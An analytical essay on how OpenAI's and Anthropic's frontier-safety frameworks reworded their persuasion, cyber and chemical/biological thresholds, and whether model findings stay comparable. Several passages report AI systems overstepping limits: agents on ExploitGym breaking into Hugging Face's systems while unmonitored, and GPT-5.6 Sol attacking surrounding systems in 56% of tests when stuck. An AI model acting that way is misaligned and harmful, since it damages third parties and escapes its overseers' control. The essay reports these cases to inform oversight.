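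New research on persuasion would help with the comparison only if it tested newer models alongside some that OpenAI had rated under the beta framework. Outsiders could use the con-artist game for this because OpenAI has released it as open source, but they would need continued access to GPT-4o, which always plays the victim.

Outside testing can continue after a developer drops a rating, as it did for autonomy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. It put this at around 30 minutes for GPT-4.5 and about an hour and a half for o3. But METR had updated its set of tasks, and OpenAI warned that the o3 result was not directly comparable with METR's earlier work. The two figures are still a sign of progress, but the ratio between them is not exact.

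### Scores before and after mitigation

Under the beta, OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on versions of the model with and without mitigations. The score without mitigations determined how much security the model needed, and the score with them determined whether OpenAI could release it. A sample scorecard in the beta listed persuasion as Medium before mitigations and Low after them.

The post-mitigation score added little in practice. OpenAI gave o1 the same ratings before and after mitigations, "to err on the side of caution". After mitigations, it still rated deep research Medium in all four categories and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion and CBRN.

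The biology results for GPT-4.5 show why repeating the same tests on the finished model was a poor way to measure safety. OpenAI's questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat. Without safety training, the model scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage. The finished model scored 0% at every stage because it refused to answer. The refusals worked on those questions, but the scores don't show how the model would respond to a user who had found a way around them. In version 2, OpenAI called re-running capability evaluations on the protected model "flawed" and stopped doing it.

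Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI reports capabilities and protections separately. The Capabilities Report, formerly called the Scorecard, covers what a model can do, based on tests of a version of the model that almost never refuses. The Safeguards Report covers each protection and the evidence that it works. A capability finding under version 2 therefore corresponds to a pre-mitigation score from before April 2025.

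The 2025 framework has no counterpart to the old post-mitigation score. The gap is largest for models below High, such as o3 and o4-mini, because OpenAI does not have to write a Safeguards Report for them. But the published post-mitigation scores had mostly repeated the pre-mitigation scores, so readers lost much less information from this change than from the removal of the Low and Medium levels.

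### What a High rating required

The beta allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its score after mitigations was Medium or lower. OpenAI could still release a model that scored High before mitigations if protections, such as limiting access to trusted users, lowered its score to Medium.

Under version 2, OpenAI can release a model rated High if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. This judgement about the remaining risk replaced a target that had a written definition.

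The new rule gives the company more discretion, but the old target may have been easier to meet than it appeared. If refusals alone could bring GPT-4.5's biology scores down to zero, they could probably have done the same for a more dangerous model, and its score after mitigations would then have looked safe. The new rule is a better test, although outsiders are less able to check the result.

The consequences of a High rating now also depend on the category. In biology and chemistry, a model rated High needs strong security and safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model acting harmfully on its own before using it widely inside the company. For AI self-improvement, the guidelines for High list only security controls.

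The beta allowed OpenAI to keep developing a Critical model once mitigations had lowered its score to High. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

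If OpenAI releases a High model in 2026, this will not show that the company has accepted a risk it would have refused in 2023. The beta's limit applied to a score after mitigations, which OpenAI no longer produces. None of the five models in the ratings table reached High, so they provide no earlier case for comparison.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' objections

OpenAI gave a reason for each removal. It dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". It also introduced five criteria that a tracked category must meet. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

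OpenAI said that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it causes need society-wide solutions. It did not specify which criterion persuasion fails. It moved nuclear weapons to its research categories because no one can study them fully without classified information, even though it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. It considered its threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication too immature.

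The explanation for Low and Medium is only partly convincing. The beta did not require any specific action when a model reached Medium, and a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, had said that the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all". But OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that it had strengthened its mitigations for CBRN and persuasion because these risks had recently risen to Medium. It gave a similar explanation after the four Medium ratings for deep research. The level therefore influenced the company's work, and it was also the upper limit for release. Whether anyone acted on a Medium rating hardly matters for comparing findings over time.

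The LessWrong post also called the High thresholds "alarmingly high". If this is right, removing the Medium threshold matters more, because "below High" then covers a very wide range of capability.

Another complaint in the post was that OpenAI did not appear to have fine-tuned GPT-4o for its evaluations. Weak testing of an early model could make later progress look larger than it was. The complaint does not hold for biology, where OpenAI used a specially trained version that answered dangerous questions directly. For the other categories, OpenAI mentioned custom training only "where relevant", so it is unclear which of those evaluations used it, if any.

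Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that society could not deal with a Critical model, even with advance warning, and that OpenAI should not leave High models to others either. This argument is about who is responsible for preventing harm and has little bearing on whether two findings are comparable.

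Mowshowitz also objects that a preparedness framework is supposed to track risks long before they become problems. If OpenAI starts rating persuasion again only once the ability has become dangerous, it will have no recent findings to show how quickly it grew. OpenAI could have avoided this by continuing to publish persuasion results without using them to decide whether to release a model. This would have taken little extra work, since both of the games it used to test GPT-4.5 run automatically.

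## Reworded and missing thresholds for cyberattack capability

In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and divided up model autonomy. It kept cybersecurity but reworded both remaining levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, but whether Astra would also have been Critical under the 2023 framework depends on a few words about which targets count.

### Critical: from all software to many critical systems

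In both versions, a model can reach Critical by either of two routes. For the exploit route, the model must work without human help to find software flaws that the makers don't yet know about and write zero-day exploits, which are working methods of breaking in through those flaws. For the attack route, the model is given a broad goal and must devise a new strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened (well-defended) targets.

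| Part of the threshold | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit route: quality | Working zero-day exploits of all severity levels | Same |
| Exploit route: kind of target | Software projects in general | Hardened, real-world critical systems |
| Exploit route: number of targets | "All" | "Many" |
| Exploit route: human help | None | None |
| Attack route | New strategies against hardened targets, from a broad goal | Same |

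Read literally, OpenAI's 2023 exploit route to Critical was nearly impossible to meet, because a single program without an exploitable flaw would keep every model below the threshold. Read more generously, it required a model to succeed against whatever software its testers chose. A model that could do that could also break into many hardened critical systems, so it would meet OpenAI's 2025 wording. The 2025 threshold for Critical is therefore easier to meet than the 2023 one, since the attack route did not change.

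A model found "not Critical" today is also "not Critical" under the 2023 wording, but a "Critical" finding carries over only if the model met the threshold through the attack route.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz complained in December 2023 that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, and the new wording partly addresses this. OpenAI did not explain the change. In its rationale for the threshold, it still warns of exploits "for all software", although a model no longer needs to produce these to reach the threshold.

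### High: lower targets, but a different test

The changes to High are harder to sort out because OpenAI rewrote the whole definition.

| Part of the threshold | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using flaws | Proofs of concept for "high-value exploits against hardened targets" | Automated discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| Carrying out operations | From start to finish, following a detailed strategy | From start to finish, against "reasonably hardened targets" |
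| Human help | None, apart from the strategy | "Automating", with no stated limit on help |
| Effect on attackers | Not part of the definition | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |

Some of these changes make High easier to reach. In 2023, OpenAI meant scarce exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner, and it excluded weaker abilities that attackers could already buy cheaply. A flaw can be operationally relevant while being much less valuable than those exploits. OpenAI also introduced the 2025 routes with the word "including", so a model could presumably qualify by removing some other bottleneck.

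Other changes make High harder to reach. In 2023 a proof of concept, which only demonstrates that an exploit is possible, was enough, but the 2025 wording requires exploitation. The 2023 wording also allowed a person to give the model a detailed plan. The 2025 wording doesn't mention one, and a model that needs an expert's plan may not count as automating the operation. The 2023 text also included operations "involving the above tasks", which could mean exploits against hardened targets or the easier tasks listed under Medium, such as moving through a network towards a goal. If OpenAI meant the easier tasks, only the 2025 version sets a minimum for the target's defences.

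Strictly, then, the 2025 threshold for High is neither harder nor easier to meet. In practice it is probably easier, because a model that can demonstrate new exploits against the best-defended products would almost certainly remove a bottleneck for somebody. OpenAI argued much the same in 2023, writing that such an ability would "unblock many" attackers.

On either view, a High rating from OpenAI does not establish whether a model would have met the 2023 beta threshold. The difference between the views matters for models rated below High. If the new threshold really is easier to meet, then o3 and o4-mini, which were rated below it, would not have been High under the beta either. This is consistent with their scores on the capture-the-flag challenges.

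The word "existing" could also move the threshold without any revision. OpenAI measures a model's help against a fixed baseline for biology (the tools of 2021) and for AI self-improvement (its researchers' output in 2024), but it gives no baseline year for cybersecurity. As attackers get better tools from elsewhere, fewer bottlenecks remain for a new model to remove. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that this threshold also triggers the safeguards against a misaligned model, and expresses moderate worry about the cyber thresholds.

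OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its companion document for regulators, introduced a third wording in May 2026. It sorts cyber capability into three tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Tier 2 resembles High but also requires the model to give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A model that removed bottlenecks only for a large state hacking unit could therefore reach High but not Tier 2.

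### From High to Critical in seven months

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In December, OpenAI warned that coming models might reach its High threshold for cyberattack capability. Its later findings all use the 2025 wording of that threshold.

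| Date | Model | Finding for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | First model at this level | Treated as High |
| Before August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, not Critical |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical |

"Treated as High" may be only a precaution, so the February entry shows when stronger safeguards began and is a less reliable guide to when a model gained the ability.

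The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is easier to interpret. OpenAI had rated Sol High under the same definition it later applied to Astra, so the finding changed because of the model, not a revised definition. Results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, also suggest that Astra is more capable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports scores of 78.5% for Sol and 100% for Astra.

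Known flaws are an imperfect test because a model's training data may have included the answers. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff in April. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

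In further tests, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from all this that Astra met the Critical threshold and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

This evidence clearly shows the right kind of ability, but it gives less support for the claim that the ability extends to "many" systems. OpenAI described results for a browser component, a browser and an operating system, so anyone relying on the published tests has to extrapolate to other systems. Later results for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training in finding software flaws, make that extrapolation more plausible. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity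 flaws in Firefox and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. But GPT-6 Cyber is more specialised than Astra, and these figures don't show how much the researchers helped.

### Whether Astra would have been Critical in 2023

The published evidence does not meet the 2023 threshold by the exploit route. Success against a few products, however well defended, cannot show that a model can break "all software projects". GPT-6 Cyber scored only 48.5% on ExploitGym, even though the test tells the model which flaw to exploit. Some of the hardest tasks may be impossible, but a model that could exploit any software would presumably score higher.

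That leaves the attack route, which OpenAI never changed. OpenAI did not state which route Astra met, but its plain-language summary of the finding matches the 2025 exploit route. If OpenAI relied on that route alone, its finding does not show that Astra meets the threshold as worded in 2023.

Astra's results are still somewhat relevant to the attack route. In 2023, OpenAI gave new zero-day exploits as an example of what makes an operation novel, and Astra produced several. It is less clear whether taking over one browser or one operating system amounts to a complete attack, or how much direction the experts gave. The best public evidence came in December, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 11 completed runs. However, a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, as Mathur notes in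 *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Critical for cybersecurity | 2023 wording | 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not crossed (inferred) | Not crossed (published) |
| Astra | Probably crossed, by the attack route | Crossed (published) |

Sol's entry in the 2023 column is reliable because Sol did not meet the 2025 threshold, which is easier to meet than the 2023 one. Astra's entry is a judgement, and OpenAI could confirm or correct it by stating whether Astra met the attack route.

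In July 2026, AI agents working on ExploitGym compromised Hugging Face's systems. The incident is hard to fit into this series. OpenAI says Astra, which was not involved, is the first model it has designated Critical, so the model that broke in had not received that designation. This may be because the target did not count as hardened, the method was not new, or OpenAI never judged the model against the threshold. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

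A finding about a model's ability also doesn't show what the model tends to do with it. OpenAI based a test on the incident to see whether models would attack surrounding systems when they could not solve their assigned task. With cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra is the more capable attacker. The move from High to Critical is therefore not a measure of overall danger.

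### Rewriting the framework as models reach its lines

When OpenAI published the 2025 version, it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. A Critical model needs safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework's appendix gives detailed examples only for High. OpenAI instead set out its requirements for Astra in posts on its website. These requirements cover misuse by people and harmful actions the model takes on its own, both during development and after release.

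On 18 August, between its two announcements about Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. The eWeek article *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described a rewrite of "the whole thing", which goes further than anything in OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's reasons mostly concern how it protects models during training. It wanted the framework to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security, and to apply them both before and after release. Until then, it had monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that no such monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief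 scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

These are good reasons to change the rules for training, and none requires redefining Critical. But OpenAI also wants the framework to "better reflect the capabilities of future models", which could well mean new thresholds. OpenAI had not published the new text by early December 2026, but in November it described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to public release.

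The next comparison depends on how the new text defines Critical. If OpenAI raises the threshold, a later model could be "not Critical" and still be better at cyberattacks than Astra. Readers with evidence that the model was at least as capable as Astra could conclude that it crosses the 2025 threshold, but they could not tell how far it exceeded Astra. If OpenAI keeps Critical as it is and adds a higher level, the old findings remain usable, but no earlier model will have a result at the new level.

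A new level could still be an improvement, because the current scale cannot separate models that have reached Critical. ExploitBench has the same problem now that Astra has scored 100%. OpenAI's published cyber tests have also shifted towards the Critical threshold. The GPT-6.2 system card lists separate biology evaluations for High and Critical, but lists cyber threshold evaluations only for Critical.

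OpenAI could keep its findings comparable over time by judging Astra under the new wording and publishing the result. It still has the model and the test results, so this would take far less work than the original assessment. Outsiders have particular reason to want the result because a Critical finding led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to its strongest cyber abilities, which gives the company a commercial interest in where the new threshold is set. OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite are believable, but readers would still need Astra's result to see whether the threshold had changed in practice.

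### Anthropic's policy has no line to cross

Anthropic did not set a cyber threshold in 2025. Version 2.2 of its policy instead put "cyber operations" on a separate list of abilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. The stated concern was that a model could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

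Anthropic said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, partly because defenders could use the same abilities. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and record important results alongside its Capability Reports. It planned to settle the threshold in a later version of the policy, but the threshold table in the 2026 version still has no row for cyberattacks.

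The system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and later models could therefore report test scores, experts' assessments, comparisons with earlier models and any limits on access, but not whether a model had crossed a cyber threshold under the policy. A four-cell table would be blank for Anthropic, regardless of how dangerous its models were.

The AI Safety Level of a Claude model doesn't fill this gap, since protections that Anthropic applied because of biology can't be used to judge hacking ability. The lack of a Critical finding also doesn't mean that Claude models are weaker attackers than OpenAI's. Mythos Preview completed an easier network test from the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, months before OpenAI announced its first Critical finding.

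Having no threshold has some merit, because Anthropic can't make its findings harder to compare by rewording one. If it repeats the same tests, readers can follow the scores from one model to the next. The argument about defenders also has some support, since Mozilla has already fixed many of the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found.

Without a formal threshold for cyberattack capability, no result obliges Anthropic to announce that a model has become dangerous or to stop work while it improves its safeguards. OpenAI's threshold, though loosely worded, led to a dated public statement about Astra. An outsider could treat Anthropic's description of cyber operations as an informal threshold and judge Claude models against it, but would have to decide what "significantly enhance" means, which the policy does not explain.

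## Rewritten thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Since March 2025, Anthropic has had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training, and the higher one concerns groups that already have money and expertise. Anthropic has since rewritten the lower threshold once and the higher one twice. It has not reported that any Claude model crosses the higher threshold, so its findings look consistent over time even though they are based on three different versions of that threshold.

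### The lower threshold: fewer weapons and a minimum level of harm

The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the lower threshold as it stood in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses the same definition and labels it CBRN-3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces it with a threshold for "non-novel" weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1. The wording of this newer threshold is unchanged in version 3.4.

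| Part of the threshold | Version 2.2 (CBRN-3) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (CB-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Same |
| Help | "Significantly help" | Same |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Harm | No minimum | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |

Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. A model that could help a novice only with a radiological weapon would have met the 2025 wording, but no threshold now covers it. A model that helped with a chemical weapon too small to cause a catastrophe would also have crossed the 2025 threshold but would not cross today's.

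How much harder the new threshold is to meet depends on what "catastrophic" means, which Anthropic does not quantify. A footnote describes "catastrophic risk" as the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and leaves legal definitions to separate compliance documents. But the higher threshold in version 3.0 mentions COVID-19 as a past catastrophe, so "catastrophic damages" can't be limited to threats to human survival.

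A model that crosses CB-1 therefore also crosses CBRN-3, but the published findings rarely establish that a model has crossed either threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, so it applied a precautionary standard. In 2026 it wrote that it "treats" its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that new models at the public frontier get the CB-1 protections by default, and that the company has focused instead on improving its tests for the higher threshold. These findings show which protections a model has, but little about how much models' ability to help novices has grown since 2025.

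### The higher threshold: from state programmes to missing specialists

Anthropic added the higher threshold, CBRN-4, in version 2.1. It replaced CBRN-4 in version 3.0 with a threshold labeled CB-2 in the system cards, and rewrote that threshold in version 3.3 under the same label.

| Part of the threshold | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
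| What the model does | "Substantially uplift" weapons development | "Significantly help" to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts, from design to deployment |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological, newly developed |
| Harm | No minimum | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

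In 2025, Anthropic gave three examples of uplift to a state programme: designing new weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers. An appendix narrowed this to a working definition, under which the model had to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed programme. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about that model's release, quotes another description, in which a second-tier state programme reaches the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. The blogger objects that a model could give a state significant help and still stay below this threshold.

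Version 3.0 made the threshold easier to cross by counting help to any threat actor, but harder by adding a minimum level of harm. A model that greatly accelerated a state's existing chemical weapons programme could have crossed CBRN-4 as worded in the main table, but it would cross the version 3.0 threshold only if the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. A model might also give a private team significant help with a weapon that destructive without raising the team to the level of a world-class state programme. That model would cross the version 3.0 threshold but not CBRN-4 under the 2025 working definition. The version 3.0 threshold is therefore not harder or easier to cross in every case, but it is probably harder for most models because the harm condition is so demanding.

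Anthropic said it revised the threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, in the Opus 4.8 system card, it described the change as a clarification of what it had always meant.

Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this description in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calling the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross and the change a weakening of the policy. The new wording addresses only one obstacle, the shortage of world-leading specialists, but Mowshowitz thinks many obstacles together protect the public. A well-funded state might succeed with less accomplished experts, and a model may not need to cover the whole process to be dangerous. Another commentary, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, also concludes that Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross.

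"Strictly" is slightly too strong, because Anthropic lowered the minimum harm in the same revision. A model that could replace a specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Still, the critics are probably right about the models that exist now. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview fell short in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue, which are the abilities a team would hire a leading specialist for. A model with these weaknesses could save a weapons team a great deal of time, which might amount to significant help, without coming close to replacing the specialist.

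The revision also changed which danger the threshold describes. A state programme that already employs world-leading specialists doesn't need a substitute for them, so a model that merely made its work faster would not cross the version 3.3 threshold. A "not crossed" finding therefore no longer directly addresses this threat, though Anthropic still worries about it. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a post about the public version of Mythos 5, that access to frontier models could accelerate the weapons programmes that several states probably maintain. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because of concerns about sophisticated actors.

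### Findings under three wordings

| Date | Model | Version in force | Finding on the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.2 | Not crossed (inferred) |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | Not crossed |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | Not crossed (inferred) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3.1 | Not crossed |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3 | Not crossed |
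| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 3.3 | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.3 or 3.4 (same wording) | Not crossed |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.4 | Not crossed |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.4 | Not crossed |

The entries for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 are inferred from the safeguards Anthropic chose. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers threat models at both ASL-3 and ASL-4. The company released both models with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, so its choice of ASL-3 implies that neither model had crossed that threshold.

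The series breaks twice, between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and again between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 could bridge the first break, because Anthropic examined it under both frameworks within a month. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published later in February 2026, had Opus 4.6 as its main subject and organised its chapters around the new threat models. Opus 4.6 almost certainly falls below the version 3.0 threshold, because the more capable Mythos Preview did not cross the identically worded threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

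It is less certain whether Mythos Preview would have crossed CBRN-4. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic said it was uncertain how much such models might speed up weapons development by people who already have expertise. In 2025, Anthropic had listed substantial acceleration as one of its examples of crossing the threshold. But the working definition in the appendix required more than acceleration, so Mythos Preview may well have stayed below CBRN-4 too.

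For Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied on its finding for Mythos Preview. Because Opus 4.8 was weaker overall, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model) or trials with human participants. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests. Anthropic discounted one of these results because the scoring script had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview, and judged that the other did not point to a material increase in uplift. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether Anthropic should have skipped the fuller assessment when the threshold had just changed. It also notes that falling short of the new threshold does not show whether Opus 4.8 reaches the old one.

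Anthropic addressed the change of wording by writing that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. This fills the cell in the four-cell table for an older model under the newer rules. It doesn't fill the cell for a newer model under the older rules, which matters more for Mythos 5.

| Higher threshold | Version 3.1 wording | Version 3.3 wording |
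|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not crossed (published) | Not crossed (Anthropic's view of its past arguments) |
| Mythos 5 | Unresolved, may have crossed | Not crossed (published) |

When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This appears to meet part of the version 3.1 threshold, which concerned models that could "significantly help threat actors". That threshold also required the help to extend to weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, and Anthropic did not specify whether the uplift from Mythos 5 does. If it does not, the model is below both the older and the revised thresholds. If it does, Mythos 5 would have been Anthropic's first model to cross the higher threshold under the older wording, but because of the May revision, the result in June was again "not crossed".

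Mowshowitz had hoped Anthropic would say openly if a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and understood that Opus 4.8 did not. Anthropic could fill the empty cell for Mythos 5 with a sentence about the scale of harm, without describing any weapon.

Later findings use the wording of version 3.3, so they are easier to compare with each other. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It found that Opus 5.5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold either, and found the same for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

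Even when the wording of a threshold stays the same, applying it takes a lot of individual judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, agrees from the public evidence that the model probably does not cross CB-2. But it notes that the finding depended heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the biological and chemical evidence before release, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks. With so few experts, a change in who takes part could change the finding from one model to the next, even if the threshold stayed the same and the models differed little.

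### Fixed and moving baselines

A baseline that moves with each release can hide growing uplift, and the choice of a fixed year also affects the result. Suppose a novice could get 20% of the way to some goal with 2021 tools, 25% with 2023 tools, 60% with last year's AI model and 65% with the newest one. The newest model's uplift is 45 percentage points over the 2021 tools, 40 over the 2023 tools and only 5 over last year's model.

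Both developers have used fixed years, though not for every threshold.

| Threshold | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic, lower, since version 3.0 | None |
| Anthropic, higher, versions 2.1 and 2.2 | None in the definition, but a footnote sets 2023 as the aim for the whole policy |
| Anthropic, higher, versions 3.0 to 3.2 | None |
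| Anthropic, higher, since version 3.3 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High, 2025 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, 2025 | None |

Anthropic dropped its baseline from the threshold table in version 3.0 and restored it three months later, but only for the higher threshold. Its practice may have changed less than its wording. In the Opus 4.8 system card, it measured uplift against what a well-resourced team could do without frontier models, and again gave the best models of 2023 as its example. For the lower threshold, the current wording would let Anthropic use a later year, which would make CB-1 even harder to reach because novices can do more with newer tools.

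The fixed year is especially important in version 3.3. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a team do something that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the AI models of 2023. If the comparison were with current models, the threshold could stop working soon after a model first crossed it. Once a widely available model could replace the specialist, no team would otherwise need to recruit one, so every later model would count as "not crossed".

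The meaning of the main definition can still change over time because Anthropic describes scarce expertise as "currently" the primary barrier to developing such weapons. If models removed that barrier and practical laboratory skill became the main obstacle, it would be unclear what the threshold described. Anthropic could prevent this by tying "currently" to 2023 as well.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview as a ceiling for Opus 4.8, reasoning that if the stronger model had not crossed the threshold, the weaker one had not either. This differs from a moving baseline, where Anthropic would subtract the older model's help from the newer model's. The reasoning is sound as long as Anthropic has assessed Mythos Preview properly and Opus 4.8 really is weaker in the relevant skills.

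### OpenAI's wording since 2025

Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This threshold closely resembles Anthropic's lower one but is easier to cross, for three reasons. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, a weaker baseline than Anthropic's, which uses the tools of 2023, when capable chatbots were already available. OpenAI's definition covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it. OpenAI's definition also sets no minimum harm, although its framework as a whole deals only with severe harm.

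A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the highest-risk class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or, when connected to suitable equipment, produce a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement. A model that could do the second only for a known, regulated agent would be Critical for OpenAI but would not cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Conversely, a model might replace a specialist for a team of recent PhDs but add little for an established expert. The findings "High but not Critical" and "CB-1 but not CB-2" therefore cannot be used to rank the two companies' models, even though they sound equivalent.

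OpenAI's findings are easier to compare with one another. OpenAI rated o3 below High for biology and chemistry in April 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra at High in November 2026, using the same written threshold and baseline year. The change in rating therefore reflects a difference between the models, unless OpenAI also changed its tests or how much doubt it tolerated. No two Anthropic findings that use the same wording of the higher threshold are this far apart in time.

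### Keeping an old baseline usable

A baseline year becomes harder to use over time. Today's trial participants have learned to work with AI, and testers cannot easily recreate the internet of 2023 for them. Results that researchers collected at the time are more reliable. Anthropic has similar data from a biology task by Dyno Therapeutics, which has tested 57 human specialists on it since 2018. Opus 4.8 scored above the 90th percentile of these specialists at predicting results, but its designs did not reach the 75th percentile.

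Anthropic also added two new scores to this task because they separated recent models better. The new scores changed the models' ranking, but Anthropic kept applying its benchmarks to the original scores to stay consistent with earlier system cards. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 estimated that people had received two to ten times more resources than the model, whose allowance cost about $50, so the comparison with human results may understate what the model can do.

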